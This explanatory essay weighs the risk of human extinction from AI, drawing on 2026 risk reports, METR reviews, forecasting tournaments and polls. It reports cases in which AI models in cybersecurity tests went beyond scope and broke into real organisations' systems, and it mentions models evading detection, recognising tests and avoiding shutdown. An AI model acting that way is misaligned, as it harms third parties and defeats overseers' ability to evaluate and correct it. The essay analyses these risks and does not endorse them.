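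If developers select AI systems by discarding those they catch misbehaving, the ones that remain may be harmless or may be better at avoiding detection. Lessons from a weak system also may not apply to a much stronger one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

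Several incidents in 2026 showed how well correction works in practice. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and, on 30 July, disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were running in exercises built by one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

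The first search missed some records. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they included evidence of a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. It notified everyone affected.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem when it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did in such tests at the time, but it no longer does so.

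In these cases people found the failures, published them and changed their methods, as the sceptics would predict. But they took about seven months to discover the January break-in, and found it partly by chance, even though nothing suggests that the model had tried to hide it.

Correcting a failure also depends on diagnosing it accurately. Calvin also objects to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that such incidents were best understood as results of the misconfiguration, not evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from the letter, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. If a developer fixes the network settings when the problem is in the model, the next failure may be worse.

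### METR's review of the risk in July 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February to July 2026 argues that the company's models probably have no powerful hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases. Even so, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

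Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

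The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on an internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the company's checks.

This is among the best evidence that AI was not about to end humanity in the summer of 2026, because it comes from outside evaluators who had no product to defend and were willing to criticise the company. It is much weaker evidence about 2030. A model might stay safe as it becomes more capable if it is safe because its goals are good, but not if it is safe because it is weak. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the risk from AI that automates research, and again found that the July models had posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that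 those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this risk.

The review also helps explain why informed people disagree sharply about AI. Those who focus on present models can reasonably see little danger of extinction, while others can reasonably be alarmed by how fast the models are improving and how little anyone can verify about their goals. To resolve the disagreement, they would have to settle how long the models' limited abilities will keep protecting people, and whether a better safeguard will be in place before that protection ends.

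### The industry's interest in doom

Many critics think the story of extinction by AI survives because it is useful to AI companies. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. Its leaders present themselves as exceptionally clever men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and an invention that might destroy the world makes them look even cleverer. They also treat technical advance as almost a law of nature, so asking whether they should stop seems pointless. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that an estimate above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter only expressed astonishment. Ball wanted journalists to ask where such numbers came from.

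Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, says apocalyptic warnings are a proven way to excite the market and influence regulation, but they also terrify the public. CSIS's James Lewis says companies and commentators compete for attention, and frightening stories attract more of it than happy ones. Marcus blames such warnings for the companies' growing power and complains that investors put in billions more every time someone says AI will kill everyone.

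Having a motive for making a claim does not make the claim false. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. Ball writes that the real counter-argument concerns framing, not "the numbers or probabilities". If so, it cannot show that the probability is low, and it does not fully support the title of his article.

A company's motives affect how much weight its warnings deserve. If someone gives catastrophe a 10% chance, and a company's leaders would warn of it with 80% probability if the danger were real and 40% if it were not, hearing the warning should raise that person's estimate to about 18%, because the warning is twice as likely if the danger is real. If the leaders would give the warning with 80% probability either way because it is good advertising, the estimate should stay at 10%. Even a completely self-interested warning should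 lower the estimate only if companies are *less* likely to warn when the danger is real. Suspicion that a warning is advertising can cancel the evidence it provides, but it does not weaken the other arguments for the danger.

Companies' motives also matter when they recommend remedies. A company could sincerely fear extinction and still prefer rules that burden its smaller competitors, or conclude too easily that the world is safer if it stays in the lead. In an interview in CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), Marcus asked why people who believed in an existential risk were working on the technology at all. He had signed the open letter calling for a pause but not the later statement on extinction. The usual answer, that less careful competitors would build it anyway, may be true, but it is also very convenient for the people who give it.

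One way to judge a company's sincerity is to look for actions that cost it money. Replying to Calvin, Amodei listed some of Anthropic's, including its support for California's AI safety law SB 53 when regulation was politically unpopular and the strong safeguards against biological weapons it put on its models. Calvin's evidence against Anthropic's sincerity includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, a revised safety policy that drops the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally, and a draft bill that would override many state laws on AI. Amodei defended most of these as ordinary business or necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that the safety measures were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

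Both lists can be accurate. The suspicion that warnings about AI are advertising also fits some people better than others. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down the research that AI companies depend on, and academics who share their fears often own no stock in those companies.

### Why resignation does not follow

Even if all the arguments for survival fail and the probability of catastrophe is high, it does not follow that people should give up. The value of trying to prevent a catastrophe depends on how much the attempt lowers its probability, not on how high that probability was to begin with. With 8 billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction from 95% to 94% saves an expected 80 million lives, the same number as reducing it from 5% to 4%.

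Someone could answer that a percentage point is harder to gain when the situation is nearly hopeless, which is sometimes true. Suppose a given amount of work always cuts the *odds* of catastrophe by a tenth, where the odds are the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of survival.

| Risk before the work | Risk after it | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 0.5 |
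| 50% | 47.4% | 2.6 |
| 95% | 94.5% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 98.9% | 0.1 |

On this assumption, the work is most valuable when the outcome is most uncertain, and someone who puts the chance of doom at 95% has about as much reason to help as someone who puts it at 5%. The reason to act disappears only as the probability approaches certainty, and the conjunction argument is strongest against certainty.

The better argument for resignation is that nothing anyone does will make a difference. Hanania guesses there is a 40% chance that no solution exists and a 40% chance that politics would prevent people from using one. Combined with his 12% estimate of the risk, that leaves about a 4% chance (0.12 × 0.6 × 0.6) that AI is an existential danger *and* people can do something about it. He still considers that high enough to justify work on the problem, though he wants technical research and fears that frightened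 governments would delay a better future, as he thinks they did with nuclear power.

If the risk were 90%, the same two discounts would leave about a 32% chance that the danger is real and preventable, so greater pessimism about AI would strengthen the case for acting. The discounts may be larger for pessimists, since people often have a high P(doom) because they doubt that any remedy will work. But then their resignation depends on that doubt, and they need evidence for it beyond the evidence that AI is dangerous. Such evidence is hard to find, because a few companies build the technology with scarce chips in enormous data centres, which governments can regulate.

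Ordinary plans are also still worthwhile when the risk is high. Education, savings and children matter in the futures in which humanity survives, and a person who puts the risk at 60% still gives those futures a 40% chance. That person might reasonably save somewhat less for old age, but saving nothing would make sense only for someone who was almost sure they wouldn't reach it.

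## Expert and forecaster estimates of extinction

Several thousand AI researchers and skilled forecasters have estimated how likely AI is to end humanity. Median answers range from about 0.1% to 20%, depending on who answered, what counted as the end of humanity and what respondents had to assume.

### AI researchers

Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), she and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 replied.

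Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three questions. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The third was the same as the first but limited to the next 100 years. The median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%, respectively. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the mean for the first question was 16.2%, much higher than the median, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

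These medians are not fully consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the answers seem to depend on what the wording brings to mind. The 100-year limit made no difference to the median, so either most respondents expect any catastrophe to come within a century or they paid little attention to the date.

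Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part in the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. People who work on AI safety probably did respond more often, but only about 10% of respondents reported a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate was still 5%.

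This defends the median well but the mean less well, because if a tenth of the respondents had answered 50%, they would have added five points to the mean and hardly changed the median. It also makes the 5% less valuable as expert testimony. People who had barely considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else, so their skill at building AI probably had little effect on their answers.

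*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many highly skilled AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety. In Grace's survey, those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates of the risk. Learning more might make experts worry more, but the people who know the arguments best are also partly selected for believing them, because those who find the arguments convincing are more likely to keep reading and to make AI safety their career.

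Selection bias is even stronger among people who volunteer an estimate in public. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no stated period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both estimates are at least ten times the median in Grace's survey.

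*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't show that researchers' estimates of extinction risk have risen, because someone who puts the risk at 5% could easily hold the same view.

### The tournament of 2022

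From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, the 169 participants included 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions that resolve within a few years. They worked through four stages, with incentives to make accurate forecasts and to persuade each other.

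The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI specialist at about 3%. Individual estimates differed far more than these medians, ranging from around one in a million to 37% even without the highest and lowest 5% of answers.

The superforecasters, whom people often cite as sceptics, put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4%, about forty times Ord's estimate of the risk from all natural causes in a century. Anyone who accepts their estimate believes that AI has made this century more dangerous than those before 1945.

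Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, gave much higher estimates of AI risk than the superforecasters did, according to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The commenter guesses that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the subject and knew more about the technology, but warns that the two groups answered different questions.

### How the question changes the answer

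People find it hard to express very small probabilities. In one experiment connected with the tournament, researchers told respondents the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when the researchers asked in the ordinary way.

AI Impacts doubts that the AI researchers' 5% also stands for a tiny probability. A person who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had all meant tiny numbers. The effect has appeared only once, and the new format may have misled people as much as the old one, since a list of freak accidents suggests that the answer should be similarly unlikely. Still, the people tested evidently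 had no settled estimate, because they would otherwise have given roughly the same one in either format.

Kestin and Soares got a very high answer with different wording and a different audience. In March 2026 they surveyed people at a Harvard talk by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people they could match across two surveys was 40–60%. They used the first of Grace's questions but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They also had people choose from seven ranges instead of writing in a number, and 40–60% was the middle range, which unsure people often choose. They acknowledge these differences and that people who attend such a talk are not typical.

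It can be unclear which outcome an estimate covers. Grace's respondents could include any disempowerment as severe as extinction in their estimates, and some wrote that they had other disasters in mind. AI Impacts concedes that the share of the 5% that refers to literal extinction is unknown and may be low. Headlines that report this figure as a 5% chance that everyone dies are therefore wrong, although disempowerment that severe would still count as an existential catastrophe.

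### The panel of 2025 and 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make new forecasts about AI every month. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and puts many of the same questions to superforecasters and the public.

The panel's ninth round, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as a five-year period in which more than a tenth of the people alive at its start die. Experts gave separate forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.

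| Progress in AI up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are not estimates of extinction, because an event that killed about 800 million people would meet the definition and leave more than seven billion alive. The definition also excludes a peaceful but permanent loss of control to AI.

Because these forecasts cover both 2050 and 2100, they bear directly on the claim that the present generation is in special danger. In the rapid scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 5% by 2050, or about 2% per decade, and 10% by 2100, which implies about 1% per decade after 2050. On these numbers, people living before 2050 face about twice the hazard rate of those living in the following fifty years. This gives some support to the idea of a time of perils, though most people who speak of a doomed generation have a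 much larger difference in mind. The calculation is rough, because forecasters like round numbers and the median for each date may come from a different person.

Superforecasters on the panel gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the median member of the public 35%. Some forecasters expected disasters of this size to lead to protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity, but others disagreed.

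Other recent estimates use a much lower threshold. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reports a study in which respondents gave a 20% chance that within five years AI would do something "catastrophic" that harms humanity or causes a million deaths. A million is roughly one eight-hundredth of the number in the panel's definition. The headline mistakenly presents the 20% probability as a share of respondents, with the claim that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities.

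The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar mistake in *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel. The piece originally treated predictions of how many panellists would later choose each scenario as probabilities of the scenarios. A panellist who was sure that progress would fall halfway between two scenarios might predict that the panel would split evenly between them, without believing that either had a 50% chance of happening. Readers pointed out the error and the institute corrected it.

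### Why the two sides stayed apart

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out why. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were experts on the subject. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement, so the concerned group came from a community in which worry about AI is common.

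The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. An existential catastrophe was defined as extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. This definition excluded a future in which billions of people lived comfortably under the permanent control of machines.

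At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The discussion accounted for little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

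The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. They also disagreed little about the next few years. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups by only 1.2 points. A single answer could still change one person's estimate a good deal. In the institute's example, a concerned participant's estimate starts at 25% and would fall to 6.2% after a reassuring result that had a 20% chance of happening, or rise to 29.7% without that result.

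The sceptics wanted to see AI behave dangerously in the real world, and theoretical arguments that it would do so did not persuade most of them. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 are closer to the evidence they wanted than anything available in 2023, but breaking into a computer system is not the same as copying oneself and resisting shutdown.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about base rates. The sceptics argued that the world usually changes slowly, so the sudden extinction of a species of eight billion is very unlikely. The concerned participants pointed to the many large mammals that died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Each group had chosen a reference class before discussing any details of AI. Freitas-Groff's comparison of reference classes showed that this choice alone can move the estimate from a tiny fraction of a percent to 50%.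 The concerned group also trusted arguments with several theoretical steps more than the sceptics did, who considered them a poor way to predict the future.

The groups agreed much more about the long run. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

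The sceptics mainly reject the claim that the danger is concentrated in the lifetimes of people now alive. If their 30% were spread evenly, the risk would be about 3.5% per century, and no generation in the next thousand years would be unusually at risk. Many of them did not find their own numbers comforting. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of an enormous disaster as they would to a 25% chance.

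Participants in both groups also said they would be strongly influenced if their peers changed their minds. Perhaps they trust their peers to notice important evidence. This may also mean that the estimates within each group, like those of Anthropic's staff, are not independent.

### Whether accuracy about AI carries over to doom

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

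| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each result two to four times as much probability.

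Across all 38 questions, however, the groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in climate technology, where the experts did worse. For example, the experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the real figure was about 10,000. The superforecasters' error about AI was therefore not simply a habit of expecting too little change.

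Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the following 18 months and found a similar pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

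Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has reason to welcome these results, but he also reports his own errors. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against a result of 40.7%. The survey's forecasts for three other tests were also right or fairly close. Its only large error was on a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was again too low. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

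Some people conclude that forecasters who underestimated AI progress have probably also underestimated the risk. The sceptics in the 2023 study assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and that assumption has been a poor guide to AI. If their low estimates of extinction also rest on it, those estimates should rise.

Others think that predicting AI's progress and predicting its dangers are separate skills. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This is weak evidence, because there were few such questions and many had nothing to do with AI. A stronger argument is that a method can score well on ordinary questions and still be useless for predicting extinction. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a formula that predicted no change, and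 that formula would put the chance of extinction at zero. The leaders of AI companies may have forecast progress well because they knew what they were about to release, which would not help them judge whether it is dangerous.

The first argument would change some of the 2023 study's figures more than others. The median sceptic already gave a 90% chance of very capable AI by 2100. Raising that to 100% would increase an estimate of 0.12% only to about 0.13%, because nearly all of the sceptic's doubt is about what such an AI would do. The faster progress is a stronger reason to revise the date of 2450. A sceptic who expected AI to displace humans this century would presumably have to move much of that 30% chance of severe harm into this century too. The record since 2022 is therefore a better reason to expect the danger sooner, which is what matters for people now alive, than to think it larger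 in total.

Faster progress also makes the panel's rapid scenario more likely than its members would have thought a few years ago. Splitting the probability evenly between the two scenarios gives a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and giving the rapid scenario 90% raises that to 9.2%.

AI systems can now make such forecasts themselves. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the first of Grace's questions. Their answer of 10% is twice the researchers' median, but it is hardly independent of human opinion, because the models learned from human writing that includes these surveys and the warnings about AI. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how well this skill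 carries over to other kinds of question.

More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will again have been more accurate about the technology, but that won't settle whether to trust their 3% estimate for extinction.

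## How many people expect the end, and how they act

Nearly a third of the Americans surveyed in *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) believed that the world would end within their lifetime. The survey took place well before Coxon resigned, so his warning did not affect the answers.

The researchers ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people to develop a questionnaire. After publicly recording their hypothesis and planned analysis, they gave the questionnaire to 1,409 American adults. It measures five beliefs about the end: how soon it will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it, how much influence the person has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

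Each participant also read about one randomly chosen type of global risk, such as natural disasters, nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated AI. They rated how severe the risk was and how much harm from it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget.

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes the same pattern among people who expected humans to cause the end. Those who expected a divine force to cause it were less willing to support such measures. People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk but also favoured more extreme action, which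 puzzled the researchers.

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone soon believes the end is near and man-made, and in this survey both beliefs were associated with support for action. This is some evidence against the idea that expecting doom makes people give up, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the risks at random but not the beliefs. A person who already wants drastic action on climate change may come to describe the world as ending, or some third trait may produce both attitudes. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, which rules out some of these explanations. Supporting martial law in a questionnaire is also easy, so the answers may not predict what people would do.

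The one-third figure does not mean that a third of Americans expect human extinction. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were the most likely to expect a divine end and tended to see it as a step towards something better, while nonreligious people thought the end less imminent. In 2010, 41% of Americans said Jesus Christ would definitely or probably return by 2050, according to Pew Research Center's *War, Terrorism and Global Trends*. Many of them would call that the end of the world, though few would consider it an existential catastrophe. Billet and colleagues also deliberately recruited people from a range of religious groups, so the share in the whole country may be different.

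### Whether the young have always been more afraid

The University of Michigan's Monitoring the Future project has surveyed American school leavers every year since 1975. One item asks whether they agree that "nuclear or biological annihilation will probably be the fate of all mankind" within their lifetime. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) reports that between 1976 and 1982 agreement rose from 23% to 35% among boys and from 20% to 36% among girls. Most of the class of 1982 also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again, which is hard to reconcile with the first answer.

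Young people elsewhere were at least as gloomy. Beardslee cites polls in which about half of West Germans aged 18 to 24 expected nuclear war to destroy the world, and 52% of British teenagers thought a nuclear war in their lifetime was extremely or quite likely.

In the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems*, the share of American seniors who worried about nuclear war often or sometimes fell from 69.4% in 1984 to 45.1% in 1990 and 21.6% in 1996. Worry about pollution rose from 49.1% to 62.9% over the same twelve years. All these students were about 18 when they answered, so youth alone can't explain the change, but the end of the Cold War in the middle of the period can.

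In Pew's 2010 survey, 68% of adults under 30 expected another world war by 2050, compared with 56% of older adults. But the under-30s were the only age group in which fewer than half expected terrorists to attack the United States with a nuclear weapon.

In 2021, researchers led from the University of Bath surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change. RealClearPolicy's *Why Are We So Gloomy?* (2023) reports that 75% thought the future was frightening and 56% thought that "humanity is doomed". Among the Americans, 46% thought humanity was doomed, according to Faster, Please's *Our culture is creating a generation of doomsters and gloomsters*.

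The difference between the 46% and the roughly 36% of 1982 does not show that young Americans have become more pessimistic, because the two surveys used different statements. The 1982 statement specified annihilation within a lifetime, while the 2021 statement had no deadline, and a person can call humanity doomed without expecting it to die out. The 2021 survey also included nobody over 25, so it cannot show that the young were more pessimistic than their parents.

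A single poll can't separate the effect of being young from the effect of belonging to a particular generation, because everyone who was 20 in 2021 was born around 2001. Pollsters have to ask the same question over many years to do that, and even then, a change may reflect events that affected everyone. The school-leaver surveys suggest that events matter a great deal, and they give little support to the idea that today's young people are the first to expect that no generation will follow them.

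### What pollsters asked about AI

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Critics complained that earlier questions in the poll had put people in a fearful mood, so YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people. This time it changed the order of the questions, asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. In both polls 46% were very or somewhat concerned.

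Other pollsters have asked different questions since then. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, which Public First conducted on 13–15 September, a few days after Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September.

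| Poll | View | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, March 2025 | The same | 37% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | The same | 43% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% of voters |
| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
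| Politico, September 2026 | This is "almost certain" | 17% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Someone could consistently give all the worried answers in this table except "almost certain". A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may be very concerned and call the risk moderate without thinking extinction likely. The 73% and the 27% are therefore compatible, and neither measures how many Americans expect AI to kill everyone. The word "concerned" is particularly unclear, because some people use it to mean that an outcome is probable and others to mean that it would be terrible.

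Mentioning a cause also makes people more worried. In YouGov's second poll, 43% were concerned about the human race ending for any reason, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. If these were probabilities, the second could not be higher, because nuclear weapons are only one possible cause. A similar gap appeared in 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, only 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Both AI figures are higher even though AI is a technology, but people answered the two questions at different times.

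In 2023, liberals were slightly less concerned than conservatives, at 42% to 45%. Concern among conservatives has hardly changed since then, so the rise among liberals probably has as much to do with politics as with new evidence about AI. The Politico poll found a similar division, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

Many people worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI turning against humanity. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on a poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though such harm need not threaten the species.

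The wording of the question can change which age group is more worried about AI. In YouGov's second poll of 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in 2023 young adults were the age group least likely to say the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited.

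| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The 24-point rise in concern among under-30s was too fast to be explained mostly by new people entering the age group. More than half of the people in that group in 2026 were already in it in 2021, and concern also rose in every other age group. Young adults may be losing their enthusiasm for new technology, perhaps because of fears about jobs.

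In its second poll, YouGov also asked how likely the human race was to end within ten years, and 30% of under-30s thought it at least somewhat likely, compared with 13% of people aged 65 and over. The young were also much more concerned than the old about climate change, asteroids and an alien invasion, but concern about nuclear weapons and world war did not vary with age. A quarter of all respondents were at least somewhat concerned that aliens would end humanity, which suggests that some people will express concern about almost anything a pollster lists.

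### Parents, students and savers

Since September 2026, journalists have reported on people whose lives AI warnings have disturbed. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, who was walking home after taking her children to school when she read posts by AI insiders about human extinction and stopped in the street. Stories like this show that some parents are frightened, but researchers need to compare frightened people with others to find out how fear changes what people do. Most such research concerns nuclear war and climate change.

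Many young people say that fear affects their plans. In a 1984 Gallup survey that Beardslee cites, 49% of American teenagers said the possibility of nuclear war had some influence on their plans for the future, and 25% described the influence as serious. In the ten-country climate survey, 39% were hesitant to have children. People who hesitate may still have children, though, and they also hesitate because of money, housing or the lack of a partner.

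Teenagers who feared nuclear war generally still cared about their own futures. In California in 1983, students ranked nuclear war third among their worries, just behind getting bad grades. In Toronto a year later, 24% of students reported some desire to live only for today because of the nuclear threat. But those who felt afraid almost every day thought more about their personal futures than the others, and felt more able to influence politics. The students who reported no fear expressed the most helplessness and had the least interest in planning ahead.

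One explanation is that concern and despair are different attitudes. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors*, an analysis of the Monitoring the Future surveys, found that the two were barely correlated. Students who were concerned about nuclear war tended to be interested in government and to think they could affect it. A poll that measures only concern doesn't separate these students from the ones who had lost hope.

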